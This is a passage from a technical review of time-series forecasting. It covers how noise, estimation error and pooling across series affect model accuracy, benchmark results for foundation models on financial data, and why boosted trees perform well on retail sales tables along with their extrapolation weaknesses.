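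Forecasts can be inaccurate about the size of returns and still rank shares usefully. Rahimikia and colleagues simulated a fund that each day buys the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and bets against the tenth with the lowest. The table gives the fund's Sharpe ratio (its average return divided by its volatility) before trading costs, using forecasts made from 512 days of input.

| Model | Training | Sharpe ratio |
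|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | US returns | 6.39 |
| Chronos, large | Off the shelf | 2.92 |
| Chronos, large | Off the shelf, then fine-tuned on US returns | 0.07 at best, over all input lengths |
| Chronos, small | From scratch on US returns | 5.42 |
| TimesFM, 20 million weights | From scratch on global returns and company data | 7.62 |

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on new data, made the ranking of shares worse. Rahimikia and colleagues did not adjust the developers' recommended settings, so other settings might have worked better. Training the small Chronos from random weights on only financial data closed most of the gap to CatBoost, even though it has about a fifteenth as many weights as the large Chronos. The patterns learned from other kinds of series therefore did not carry over to share returns, and the architecture was not the main obstacle.

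More training data helped further, and one version of TimesFM overtook CatBoost. Using synthetic series instead of the company data gave a comparable gain, so the amount and variety of the data seem to matter more than their financial content. However, the 7.62 came from one configuration among many, and the retrained models did not beat CatBoost consistently. The returns also shrink quickly as trading costs rise. Some models still made money at a cost of 0.2%, but all of those tested with costs lost money at 0.4%.

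## Why short, noisy series favour simple models

Part of each value in any series is noise that no model can predict, and share returns are an extreme case. Noise limits how much a better model can gain and makes a model's parameters harder to estimate. Without a lot of data, a model with many parameters can lose more accuracy through estimation errors than it gains from its flexibility. Researchers have tested this explanation on simulated series, where they know the best possible forecast.

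### The limit that noise imposes

Suppose always forecasting the mean gives an average squared error of 100, and a series' past can explain 20% of its variance. Even a perfect model would have an average squared error of 80, so its root mean squared error would be 8.9 instead of 10, a reduction of only 11%.

| Predictable share of the variance | Largest possible cut in root mean squared error |
|---|---|
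| 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 68% |

The gaps between models are smaller still. In the 20% case, a crude model that finds half of the predictable part has a squared error of 90. The perfect model's root mean squared error is less than 6% lower, a gap that a short test can easily miss. The limit also fits the M5 results, where the winner gained 53% on the grand total but only 3% on single products in single stores.

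Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SynTSBench*, added noise to a clean artificial signal and trained 15 models on the result. They measured each model's error against the noisy values, as an ordinary benchmark would, and against the clean signal. When the noise had ten times the variance of the signal, the transformer PatchTST's squared error against the clean signal was more than three times that of the convolutional network TimesNet (0.082 compared with 0.025), but its error against the noisy values was only 5% higher. When the noise had a hundredth of the signal's variance, PatchTST's error against the noisy values was 39% higher than TimesNet's.

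### The cost of estimation

The simplest forecast with a parameter is the average of $n$ past values. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the average is itself off by a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, which adds to the noise in the value being forecast. In least-squares regression, every further coefficient adds about the same amount, so with $p$ parameters the expected squared error is roughly

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n}\right)$$

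With 60 observations, such as five years of monthly sales, estimating three parameters adds 5% to the squared error, and estimating 30 adds 50%. These figures assume that the new inputs match the old ones exactly. If the inputs are instead fresh draws from a normal distribution, the added error is $\sigma^2 p/(n-p-1)$, which is still about 5% for three parameters but 103% for 30.

The error on the training data instead falls to $\sigma^2(1 - p/n)$. The model with 30 parameters therefore has a misleadingly low training error of $\sigma^2/2$, because it has fitted half of the noise.

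Extra parameters can still be worth their cost. Suppose again that the mean forecast has a squared error of 100, and that three lags can explain 15 of it and 30 lags can explain 20. If whatever the three lags miss behaves like additional noise, the first formula gives these expected errors:

| Observations | 3 parameters | 30 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 89 | 120 |
| 120 | 87 | 100 |
| 600 | 85.4 | 84.0 |
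| 6,000 | 85.0 | 80.4 |

With 60 observations, the larger model forecasts less accurately than the mean, although it is the only model that could represent the whole pattern. It becomes more accurate than the smaller model at about 430 observations, which is 36 years of monthly data or 14 months of daily data. With less noise, it needs fewer observations. If the noise variance were 5 instead of 80, the larger model would be more accurate with just 60 observations, with an error of 7.5 compared with 10.5 for the smaller model.

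Real series usually carry less information than their length suggests, because neighbouring values resemble each other. If values one step apart have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, an average estimated from 60 values is only about as precise as one estimated from seven independent values.

For neural networks, the formula is only an illustration. It describes linear regression with independent noise, and it doesn't apply when there are more parameters than observations, because least squares then has no unique solution. Researchers routinely train networks with more weights than observations. The number of weights is a poor guide to how much noise a network will fit, since stopping the training early or penalising large weights can limit the fitting. Still, as in linear regression, a network that can adapt more freely to its training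 data can fit more of the noise.

### Why pooling series permits larger models

A global model avoids much of this problem because it uses all the series to estimate the same parameters. It can also handle series that behave differently. In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) proved that for any set of local models, some single function of the series' histories can produce the same forecasts.

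A single global function can reproduce the forecasts of separate local models, because a dataset contains finitely many series and the function can assign to each history the forecast its local model would have made. Identical histories never need different forecasts, since the same local procedure gives the same forecast for each. This proves that the function exists, but not that training will find it. The function also needs the whole history. If two products have identical sales for the last 12 months but different sales before that, two local models can forecast them differently, while a global model with 12 lags must give both the same forecast. Global models therefore need more lags than local ones.

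They can also afford more. Montero-Manso and Hyndman limit how far the average error on new data, $E_{\text{out}}$, can exceed the error on the training data, $E_{\text{in}}$. For $K$ independent series, each worth $N$ independent observations, and errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

$$E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log C + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $C$ is the number of different solutions that the method can choose from for the whole dataset. If a local method picks one of three models for each series, $C$ is $3^K$, whereas a global method that picks one of three models for all the series has a $C$ of 3.

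For example, with 1,000 series of 100 independent observations each, a local method that chooses among 1,000 candidate models for each series could, at 95% confidence, have an error up to 0.19 higher on new data than in training. A global method that chooses one of the same 1,000 candidates for all the series could have an error up to 0.007 higher. The global method would need to choose among about $1{,}000^{1{,}000}$ candidates to have the same limit as the local method. These are worst cases, and a better bound does not guarantee a better forecast, but they explain why a large global network can be a smaller risk than thousands of small local models.

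The experiments in the same paper support this. A single linear autoregression with 25 lags, fitted to all 617 monthly series from the first M competition, was more accurate than ETS, ARIMA and Theta. It has 25 coefficients, while the ARIMA models, fitted separately to each series, have about 1,600 in total. Going from 12 to 13 lags reduced the error by almost 30%, probably because a model with 13 lags can take last month's value and add the change from the same time last year.

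Montero-Manso and Hyndman also compared training and test errors for one-step forecasts. The local models usually fitted the training data better than the global ones, but their errors rose more on the test data. This is evidence that the local models were weaker because they overfitted, not because they couldn't represent complicated patterns.

Pooling does not always work:

- **The global model can be too simple.** On the monthly M3 series, the pooled linear model came nowhere near the local methods, while a pooled deep network was about level with them. Dividing the monthly M4 series at random into ten groups, with a linear model for each, gave better forecasts than one linear model for all. The groups were no more alike inside than the whole dataset, so the improvement came from having more parameters.
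- **It can lack information that distinguishes the series.** When Montero-Manso and Hyndman pooled all of M4, from hourly to yearly data, a network with 12 lags had a MASE of 0.815, against 0.762 for ARIMA. Adding each series' frequency and other features as inputs reduced the network's error to 0.760. Similarly, if temperature is the only input, no single function can forecast both ice cream and umbrellas.
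- **The series may not be independent.** The bound no longer holds if, for example, a thousand products all rise and fall with the same economy.

### Simulated series with known rules

Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, varied the length and similarity of series separately. In one set of simulations, each value was a weighted sum of the previous three values plus noise, so a linear model with three lags had the correct form. The table shows the average sMAPE, which is comparable only within a column.

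| Model | 18 values per series, same weights | 180 values per series, same weights | Different weights in each series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local linear, 2 lags | 18.79 | 21.17 | 19.93 |
| Local linear, 3 lags | 19.53 | 21.22 | 19.95 |
| Local linear, 10 lags | 32.92 | 21.63 | 20.34 |
| Global linear, 3 lags | 17.71 | 21.07 | 21.72 |
| Global recurrent network | 18.12 | 21.22 | 20.88 |
| Global LightGBM | 19.25 | 21.72 | 21.85 |

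On series of 18 values, the local model with two lags beat the one with three, although three is the correct number, because omitting the third lag added less error than estimating its effect. Using ten lags greatly increased the error at that length but barely affected it with 180 values. Pooling helped most when the series were short and followed the same rule. When each series had its own weights, the local models did best if the series were long enough. On short series, the recurrent networks beat the local model with ten lags even when the weights differed.

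Flexible global models were usually the most accurate when the data followed nonlinear rules. The clearest comparison uses a process that switches between linear rules depending on its recent level. On one series of 6,000 values, a local model of the same form was best, with an error of 20.52. When Hewamalage and colleagues treated the same data as 100 series of 60 values, its error rose to 22.26 because it could learn from only one short series at a time. A global recurrent network had an error of 20.57. On a single long series from another nonlinear process, the Mackey–Glass equation, LightGBM had an error of 0.59, compared with 6.81 for the linear model. Simple models have no advantage when data are plentiful and the pattern is complicated but nearly free of noise.

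### Learning curves

*Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* used learning curves, which show how accuracy changes as training data grow, to compare classical and machine-learning methods on 90 real series. Each method started with the first 18 values of a series, forecast the next value, added the true value to its training data and repeated this up to 1,000 values. The classical methods ranked better on average up to about 144 values, and the machine-learning methods overtook them later.

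For forecasts 18 steps ahead, the machine-learning methods caught up with the statistical methods but did not overtake them. ARIMA had the best average rank over the whole curve (4.77 among ten methods), just ahead of a method based on learned rules (4.95). The machine-learning models forecast recursively, which may have reduced their accuracy at this horizon. The experiment included no neural networks or boosted trees, and one of its five machine-learning methods was a linear regression with penalised coefficients. It therefore supports the general effect of series length but provides little evidence about when a modern network would overtake ARIMA.

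In *FinStressTS*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including neural networks, on 30 kinds of simulated financial series, with features such as sudden jumps and alternating calm and turbulent periods. The networks needed substantially more data than simple models to reach the same accuracy. When the rules behind a series stayed the same, more data often did not help the networks. It helped mainly when a series switched between hidden states or when the task was to forecast a complicated range of outcomes.

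The result makes sense if volatility changes but the expected return hardly does. The best point forecast is then close to a constant, and a network trained on a million examples can learn no more about it than a simple model fitted to a thousand. For the distribution of outcomes, however, Sun and colleagues found that DeepAR gave better-calibrated probabilities in stable settings because the distribution it assumes suits changing volatility.

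### Why averaging helps unstable models most

Averaging several forecasts reduces the part of their error that they do not share. If $M$ forecasts each have an error variance of $v$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\big(Mv + M(M-1)\rho v\big) = v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

With variance $v = 100$ and correlation $\rho = 0.8$, averaging two forecasts reduces the variance to 90 and averaging ten reduces it to 82, but it can't fall below 80 however many are averaged. With $\rho = 0.5$, averaging ten reduces it to 55. Adding a different kind of model, which lowers the correlation, can therefore reduce the variance more than adding more copies of the same model.

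Averaging a forecast with a weaker one can also improve accuracy. If one forecast has an error variance of 100 and another has 144, their average has an error variance of 91 when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, which is lower than either. At a correlation of 0.8, the average has an error variance of 109, so the better forecast is more accurate alone.

Averaging helps neural networks especially, because training starts from random weights and can end in different places. Suppose a network's squared error of 100 consists of 80 from noise in the outcomes, 5 from mistakes that every copy makes and 15 from the random start. Averaging ten copies cuts the error from the random start to 1.5 and the total to 86.5. An exponential smoothing model with an error of 90 would beat the single network but not the average of ten. Averaging ten copies of the smoothing model would change nothing,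 because fitting it again to the same data gives the same forecast.

This matches the M3 re-runs, where ETS beat 50 networks of any one kind on the monthly series, but 200 networks of four kinds beat the classical pair. It may also explain why restraining the N-BEATS networks helped them individually but hurt the ensemble. Restraint makes a network more stable, which averaging had already done for the ensemble, but it can add mistakes that all the copies share.

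### When old data stop being useful

The formulas so far assume that the past and the future follow the same rule. If the rule changes, old observations reduce noise but introduce a different error. Suppose daily sales vary around a level with a noise variance of 100, and the level itself drifts by a random amount with a variance of 1 each day. A forecaster who averages the last $n$ days estimates today's level with an error variance of about

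$$\frac{100}{n} + \frac{n}{3}$$

The first term is noise and the second is drift. Their total is lowest when the average covers about 17 days, so a retailer with three years of records should use less than three weeks of them. Averaging over 100 days makes the error about three times as large.

Simple exponential smoothing handles this situation well because it gives older values steadily less weight. It gives the best possible forecast for exactly this kind of drift with normally distributed noise. Its only parameter sets how quickly the weights shrink, and the right value here is about 0.1. A flexible model fitted to the whole history has far more parameters to keep up to date. For French electricity demand in 2022, updating mattered more than the choice among several models.

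A long history can help when changes recur, because a model can learn from it how the series behaves in each of several states. This is why extra data helped with switching series in *FinStressTS*. A global model may also have been trained on another series with a similar change. Neither a long history nor training on other series helps with a change that has no precedent in the training data.

### Networks against the best possible forecast

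Tan and colleagues added noise to clean signals and also generated random series whose best forecasting method is known. The ARMA series follow the ARIMA equation without differencing. A third series depends on values up to 50 steps back. The table shows mean squared errors for forecasts ten steps ahead.

| Series | Best classical method | DLinear | PatchTST | N-BEATS | N-HiTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
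| ARMA(1,1) | 6.09 (ARIMA) | 6.47 | 7.60 | 7.64 | 9.96 |
| ARMA(2,2) | 4.20 (ARIMA) | 4.50 | 4.96 | 4.82 | 6.56 |
| Long dependence | 1.01 (ARIMA) | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.89 |
| Random walk | 5.38 (naive) | 11.24 | 6.60 | 6.70 | 21.82 |
| Pure noise | 0.99 (mean) | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.69 |

ARIMA predictably wins on series of its own form, so how far the other models trail it is more informative. On the ARMA(2,2) series, a constant forecast of the mean scored 4.80, and six of the 15 trained models did worse. Pure noise has no pattern to learn, so any error above 0.99 comes entirely from fitting the noise.

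On a noiseless sum of ten sine waves, by contrast, DLinear's squared error was less than a billionth. Its failure on the random walk is a reminder that a linear model can be large. To forecast ten steps from 96 past values, DLinear uses 1,920 weights, whereas the naive forecast uses none.

N-HiTS did worst in every row, and its error was about twice that of a mean forecast in the test with ten times as much noise as signal. It had come first in the re-runs on M3, M4 and tourism data. In those studies it was trained on tens of thousands of series, whereas Tan and colleagues trained it separately on each artificial dataset. The amount of data may explain the reversal, but the two sets of studies also used different settings and scoring.

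### A test on financial data

Financial series allow a rough test on real data, because some contain strong recurring patterns and others almost none. *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (2026), by Jeremiah Bejarano and six co-authors, compares about a dozen methods on identically prepared data. Each method forecasts a series using only that series' past values.

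*Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, gives results for 25 datasets. The table shows the median for each family of methods. $R^2$ is measured relative to the historical average, so a negative value means the forecast is worse than that average.

| Data | Measure | Historical average | Classical | Hybrid | Deep learning |
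|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis spreads (5 datasets) | MASE | 1.784 | 0.691 | 0.465 | 0.492 |
| | $R^2$ | 0 | 0.569 | 0.621 | 0.624 |
| Asset returns (12 datasets) | MASE | 0.746 | 0.832 | 0.812 | 0.726 |
| | $R^2$ | 0 | −0.038 | −0.025 | −0.029 |
| Bank and other indicators (8 datasets) | MASE | 1.823 | 0.818 | 0.786 | 0.805 |
| | $R^2$ | 0 | 0.030 | 0.097 | 0.044 |

A basis spread is the gap between two prices that should be almost equal, such as the prices of a Treasury bond and a futures contract on it. Spreads widen when funding is scarce, which tends to happen at the end of each quarter. The newer methods forecast these spreads much better. The median MASE of deep learning was 29% lower than that of classical methods, though the mean was only 10% lower (0.677 against 0.756), and the median $R^2$ was 0.62, up from 0.57. The Office of Financial Research describes the gain as a doubling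 of accuracy, which the table does not support as a comparison with classical methods.

On asset returns, no family beat the historical average on $R^2$. Deep learning had a slightly lower median MASE, which is possible because MASE uses absolute errors and $R^2$ uses squared ones. The average $R^2$ was −0.08 for classical methods, −0.26 for deep learning and −0.35 for hybrids, so the more flexible methods made larger errors when they failed. We would expect this from estimation error when the data are almost unpredictable.

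The bank indicators fit this pattern less well. Hybrids had the best medians, but deep learning had an average $R^2$ of 0.12, compared with 0.26 for classical methods. The benchmark also did not vary noise or length independently, and five sets of spreads are a small sample.

These results also don't rule out forecasting returns from other information. In *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models*, Das, Goyal and Yadav (2026) gave Chronos-2 related series as additional inputs. This improved its forecasts for every series in two groups, one of seven large technology shares and one of US interest rates. Mixing the two groups made the forecasts less accurate, so irrelevant inputs were harmful even to a model that needed no fitting. Das and colleagues measured the improvement against Chronos-2's own single-series forecasts, which are easier to beat than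 the historical average.

### Results that need another explanation

Short or noisy data does not explain several of the earlier results. The electricity dataset in the architecture benchmarks is long and regular, yet DLinear beat the transformers of its time on it. On M4, the design of the network made the difference. N-BEATS beat every entry, while a plain network with as many layers and the same training data did worse than Naive2.

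Pretrained models had their largest lead over classical ones on series with only 24 months of history, whereas if short series always favoured small models, the classical ones should have done better there. The statistical argument is consistent with this result only if the pretraining data counts as part of the sample.

The argument also does not explain why boosted trees succeed. A boosted-tree model with thousands of leaf values is not simple, and in M5 and the Rossmann contest the winning tree models had the same sales histories to learn from as the neural networks they beat.

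## Why boosted trees suit sales data, and where they fail

Boosted trees succeed in retail forecasting partly because of the form of the data. Once a forecaster has put lags, prices, promotions and holidays into columns, as in the bakery example, forecasting becomes ordinary prediction from a table. Boosted trees were for years the standard choice for all kinds of tabular data, and researchers have run controlled experiments to find out why.

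### Experiments on ordinary tables

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared tree models with four kinds of neural network on 45 datasets, using at most 10,000 training rows in the main tests. They tried about 400 settings of each model on each dataset. The tree models did better whether only a few of those settings were tried or all of them. To find out why, they altered the data in three ways, using classification tasks with numerical inputs.

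First they blurred the training targets, so that each row's target became an average over similar rows. Slight blurring clearly reduced the trees' accuracy but barely changed the networks'. The trees had evidently learned abrupt changes in the target that the networks had not learned even from the original data. Sales data contain such changes, since sales fall to zero when a shop closes on Christmas Day and may jump when a price drops below a competitor's. A tree can represent a jump with one split, whereas a network has to approximate it with a steep slope, which is harder to learn because its training favours smooth functions.

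In the second experiment, the researchers removed the less important half of the columns, and boosted trees lost little accuracy, so ordinary tables contain many columns that hardly matter. Removing them narrowed the gap between the trees and ResNet, a feed-forward network with shortcuts between its layers, while adding columns of random numbers widened it. A tree splits on one column at a time, and a column of random numbers rarely gives the best split. A fully connected network starts with some weight on every column and has to learn from limited data which weights to shrink toward zero. A forecaster using trees can therefore add dozens of columns that might not help, with little risk to accuracy.

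Finally, the researchers rotated the data, which replaces the columns with mixtures of them. Rotating a discount $d$ and a lag $x$ by 45 degrees gives the columns $(d+x)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(d-x)/\sqrt{2}$. This loses no information, but checking whether the discount is above 20% now involves both columns, and a tree that tests one column at a time needs many tests to approximate it. After random rotations the trees fell behind the networks, while ResNet's accuracy stayed the same because its first layer mixes the columns anyway. The trees' advantage therefore depends on each column having its own meaning, as price and weekday do.

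These results may not carry over directly to forecasting, because Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded time series and tables in which every column records the same kind of signal. A table of lags alone is close to the second type, and its most useful inputs are often combinations of columns, such as the average of the last seven days. A table with prices, promotions and holidays is much more like the 45 they tested. We would therefore expect trees to do well on sales data with covariates and less well on series without them. Boosted trees without covariates ranked poorly in *ModelRadar*, and XGBoost needed calendar columns on the hourly traffic data. Both findings fit this expectation, but neither study set out to test it.

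### When networks win on tables

*When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh et al., 2023) compares 19 algorithms on 176 classification datasets, with up to 30 settings each. On the 98 datasets that caused few memory or time problems, CatBoost had the best average rank (5.5). XGBoost averaged 6.9, ResNet 7.7 and LightGBM 8.5. Nearly every algorithm ranked first on some dataset and last on another. On about a third of the datasets, lightly tuning CatBoost improved results more than choosing between the best tree model and the best network at their default settings.

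Networks did comparatively well on regular data, where the columns have similar and fairly symmetrical distributions. Trees did better when some columns were heavily skewed or had long tails. Trees also did better on large datasets, the opposite of what we would expect if networks just needed more data. XGBoost came first on the seven largest datasets. On the 57 datasets with at most 1,250 rows, ResNet had a better average rank than XGBoost (6.8 against 8.3).

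Sales tables are usually skewed and large, and both properties favour trees. A few products sell hundreds of units a day while most sell hardly any, and the M5 data would fill up to 59 million rows. But both properties are only weakly related to how well trees perform. The correlation between the logarithm of a dataset's size and LightGBM's loss was about −0.3, so size accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in that loss.

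### The contest in 2026

Pretrained networks have since overtaken trees on most small and medium-sized tables. TabPFN, the network behind the forecaster TabPFN-TS, already had an average rank of 5.9 in the 2023 study, although it received at most 3,000 randomly chosen rows of each dataset. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the current version has a rating of 1,866 on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets with chess-style Elo ratings, against 1,404 for LightGBM after tuning and ensembling. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means TabPFN-3.5 should beat LightGBM in about 93% of comparisons.

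Prior Labs makes TabPFN, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. The article *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* describes a benchmark of 189 classification tasks, run by the company NeuralkAI, on which the newest pretrained models win about 83% of the time. Even RealMLP, a network without pretraining, now has a higher TabArena rating than LightGBM (1,474) when both are fully tuned and ensembled, although it took about seven times as long to train.

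Large tables are the main exception. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested eleven models on 142 datasets and found pretrained models competitive or better up to 100,000 training rows. Above that size, tuned trees and conventional networks beat them. The pretrained models also fell behind when predicting for groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, so these unfavourable findings are more credible. TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed the gaps, but tuned conventional networks still do best on the large tables, ahead of trees.

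*Beyond IID* leaves out forecasting tasks, so its results apply to sales only indirectly. TabPFN-3.5 accepts up to a million rows, so a retailer with data like M5's would have to give it a small sample. But TabPFN-TS already beat CatBoost on fev-bench, and Prior Labs reports that the general TabPFN-3.5 forecasts better on that benchmark than TabPFN-TS-3, a version built for time series. The 2022 experiments therefore explain why trees beat the neural networks of that time, but don't show that neural networks will always lose to trees.

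### A loss function for many zeros

Most of the daily values in M5 are zero, and many teams trained their models with the Tweedie loss. For an actual value $y$ and a forecast mean $\mu$, it is

$$L(y,\mu) = \frac{y\,\mu^{1-p}}{p-1} + \frac{\mu^{2-p}}{2-p}, \qquad 1 < p < 2$$

The formula comes from a distribution in which a random number of shoppers arrive each day and each buys a random amount. If one shopper arrives every two days on average, no shoppers arrive on about 61% of days ($e^{-0.5}$). The distribution therefore has a spike at exactly zero and a spread of positive values. A normal distribution, which corresponds to squared error, has no spike and gives some probability to negative sales.

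With $p = 1.5$, LightGBM's default, the loss is $2y/\sqrt{\mu} + 2\sqrt{\mu}$. The earlier product, which sells nothing on six days out of ten and five units on each of the others, has mean sales of 2. A constant forecast of 2 has an average loss of 5.66, compared with 6.00 for forecasts of 1 and 4 and 13.3 for a forecast of 0.1. The best constant forecast is therefore the mean, as it is under M5's squared-error measure.

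The Tweedie distribution also has a variance proportional to $\mu^p$, so the loss penalizes a miss of a given size less on products that sell more. Suppose a model overestimates average sales by 10% for two products, one that sells 100 units a day and one that sells one unit every four days. Under squared error, the first mistake adds 160,000 times as much to the loss as the second, so slow sellers would have almost no influence on the model. Under the Tweedie loss with $p = 1.5$, it adds 20 times as much.

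This formula does not require trees. LightGBM had it built in, but Januschowski and colleagues report that none of the neural forecasting toolkits did at the time. Jeon and Seong had to write it themselves for their third-place networks.

### Ease of use

Januschowski and colleagues wrote their analysis because the trees' success in M5 surprised them. They worked at Amazon, two of them had helped develop DeepAR, and they had considered neural networks the best models for such data. They concluded that trees' main advantage was that contestants could use them as black boxes. None of the top teams reported changing LightGBM's code, and they spent their time on new columns, validation and averaging. Contestants can also share a useful column in a forum post, while moving a component from one neural network to another is often difficult.

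Input scale doesn't affect trees, but poor scaling can badly disrupt network training. Lags of mostly-zero series are especially awkward for networks, because the forecaster has to rescale the inputs and then convert a whole probability distribution back to the original scale. Anderer, the M5 runner-up, found LightGBM consistently more accurate than DeepAR at the lower levels of the sales hierarchy.

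Retail tables also have many missing values. A product launched three months ago has no sales from a year ago, and a column for the type of binding applies to books but not to video games. LightGBM and XGBoost accept missing values as well as categories like store codes, and Amazon's random forests had an extra branch for missing values. A neural network may need these values filled in first, and the study of hygiene products found that a bad filling method can do harm.

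Boosted trees with default settings are often competitive on the first attempt. One M5 team used LightGBM with very little preparation of the inputs and came 59th out of 5,507. Fast training also lets a team test many more ideas before the deadline.

Januschowski and colleagues illustrated the contrast with DeepAR, which by default assumes that sales follow a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails. They changed only this setting, to a negative binomial distribution, which allows only whole numbers from zero upwards. The table gives quantile losses for single products in single stores. MQCNN is another Amazon network, which outputs quantiles directly. The winner is the tree-based entry that won M5's separate contest for quantile forecasts.

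| Forecast | Average loss | Median | 99.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR, Student-t (default) | 0.440 | 0.766 | 0.310 |
| MQCNN, default settings | 0.351 | 0.712 | 0.084 |
| DeepAR, negative binomial | 0.347 | 0.705 | 0.074 |
| Contest winner | 0.336 | 0.698 | 0.055 |

The change removed almost 90% of DeepAR's gap to the winner and left it 3% behind. The loss fell by 8% for the median and by 76% for the 99.5% quantile, so the default distribution had mainly been a poor fit for rare days with high sales. DeepAR evidently could forecast these series well, but a newcomer who kept the default distribution would have concluded that it couldn't.

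Part of the gap between trees and networks in M5 therefore came from usability and time. The size of that part is uncertain because the experiment covers only the product-store level, not the totals, which decided the main contest. The researchers also ran it after the contest, when the hidden sales were public.

In the early 2010s, Amazon used random forests for its hardest retail forecasting problem, products with little or no sales history. Januschowski and colleagues write that replacing them with better neural networks designed for the task took "intense research", but they give no error figures for the replacement. They still consider trees particularly attractive for smaller companies that need a working system soon, and few retailers have Amazon's data or research staff.

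### Trees on a rising series

Suppose a shop's sales grow by exactly 10 units a month, from 110 in month 1 to 340 in month 24, and a boosted-tree model forecasts each month from the month before (lag 1). In the last training row, lag 1 is 330 and the target is 340. For month 25, lag 1 is 340. None of the trees' splits can separate 340 from 330, because no training row had an input above 330. The new row therefore falls into the same leaves as the last training row, and the model forecasts at most 340, although sales will be 350.

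Recursive forecasting then repeats 340 for every later month. By month 36 sales have reached 460, and the forecast is 120 too low. Adding more trees would not help, because the forecast stays constant once every input has passed the last threshold in the model.

*Improved Sales Forecasting using Trend and Seasonality Decomposition with LightGBM* (2023) points out that Walmart's total sales in the M5 data clearly rise over time, so trees should be a poor choice for forecasting that total. Tree models won the contest anyway. One likely reason is that the forecasts covered only 28 days, in which sales growing by 5% a year rise by only about 0.4%. Another is that the leading teams trained global models on many individual products. If a product's sales rise from 20 to 30 units a day, they are outside that product's past range, but the model was trained on other products that sell 30. The problem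 is worst for the largest series and for long horizons.

### Repairs and their costs

**Differencing.** The forecaster can train the trees on monthly changes instead of sales. In the example every change is 10, so the trees forecast 10 each time, and adding the changes to the last value gives the correct 460 for month 36. On real data, differencing makes the target noisier. If each month's sales contain random noise with a standard deviation of 20, the noise in the change between two months has a standard deviation of 28. Errors also add up. If the forecast change is 1 unit too high each month, the sales forecast is 12 units too high after a year. If sales grow by a constant percentage, the changes eventually exceed any in the training data, so the forecaster has to take logarithms first.

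Another option is **detrending**, which means fitting a line through the series, training the trees on the departures from it, and adding the line back to the forecast. *Improved Sales Forecasting using Trend and Seasonality Decomposition with LightGBM* combines LightGBM with this kind of decomposition, and the winner of the Rossmann contest used a separate linear model for the trend. The forecast's accuracy then depends on how well the line predicts the trend. If the shop's growth stops in month 24, the extended line is 120 too high by month 36, which is the same size of error that trees without detrending would have made if growth had continued.

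**Linear leaves.** *SETAR-Tree* (2022) replaces each leaf's single number with a linear autoregression fitted across all the series that reach that leaf. In the example, a leaf could hold the rule "lag 1 plus 10" and follow the trend indefinitely. Each leaf then needs more data, because with ten lags and a constant, a tree with 31 leaves has 341 numbers to estimate instead of 31. This brings back the estimation error of larger models. Linear leaves also lack ordinary trees' protection against extreme inputs. If someone types 3,400 instead of 340, an ordinary tree still forecasts 340, but the linear leaf forecasts 3,410.

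*Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) uses boosted trees to learn the parameters of a time-series model, which then makes the forecast. This is possible because boosting needs only the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the trees' output, so that output can be a model parameter instead of a forecast. For instance, the trees could estimate a product's growth rate from its price and category, and the time-series model would project sales forward at that rate. The forecaster has to choose a suitable time-series model, which isn't necessary with ordinary boosted trees.

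A second weakness of trees is that a standard model gives one number per forecast rather than a range. The usual remedy is to train a separate model for each quantile. Januschowski and colleagues took the forecasts that won M5's main contest and tried a method that needs less computation. It groups training rows with similar forecasts and calculates quantiles from the actual sales in each group. If the forecast is 3 units, and actual sales were at most 6 on 90% of the training rows with forecasts near 3, then 6 is the 90% quantile. Without further tuning, this gave an average loss of 0.356 at the product-store level, 6% higher than that of the quantile contest's winner.

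### Published comparisons of trees and networks

Beyond the competitions, hundreds of papers have compared boosted trees with neural networks on time series. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Time Series Prediction* (2025) reviews 79 that ran both kinds of model on the same data. Tree models ranked only slightly higher overall, averaging 0.69 to the networks' 0.65 on a scale from 0 (last in every comparison) to 1 (first in every comparison). In the ten papers that reported training times, trees trained faster by a median factor of more than 50.

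The result depends heavily on which method each paper was written to promote. Networks scored 0.29 higher than trees in papers focused on deep learning, while trees scored 0.57 higher than networks in papers focused on trees. The survey suggests that researchers tune their favoured model more carefully than its rivals. Selective reporting could produce the same pattern, since a paper that proposes a new network is easier to publish if the network wins. Selecting papers for the survey mainly by citation count may have strengthened this effect.

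The survey also found that boosted trees did much better than recurrent networks on the largest datasets (more than about 200,000 rows) and much worse on the smallest. McElfresh and colleagues found a similar tendency on ordinary tables. But the survey's 79 papers cover tasks as different as crop classification and ride-hailing demand, so the difference may come from the type of task rather than the size of the dataset.

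The survey is of little use for classical models. It excludes ARIMA because ARIMA lost in every paper that included it. That result is hard to reconcile with the M3 re-runs and suggests that many of the papers used ARIMA as a weak baseline.

Papers with no declared favourite model are the most informative, and in those the trees scored 0.18 higher. This gap still reflects more than the quality of the models, because models with good default settings suffer least when researchers have little time to tune each one.
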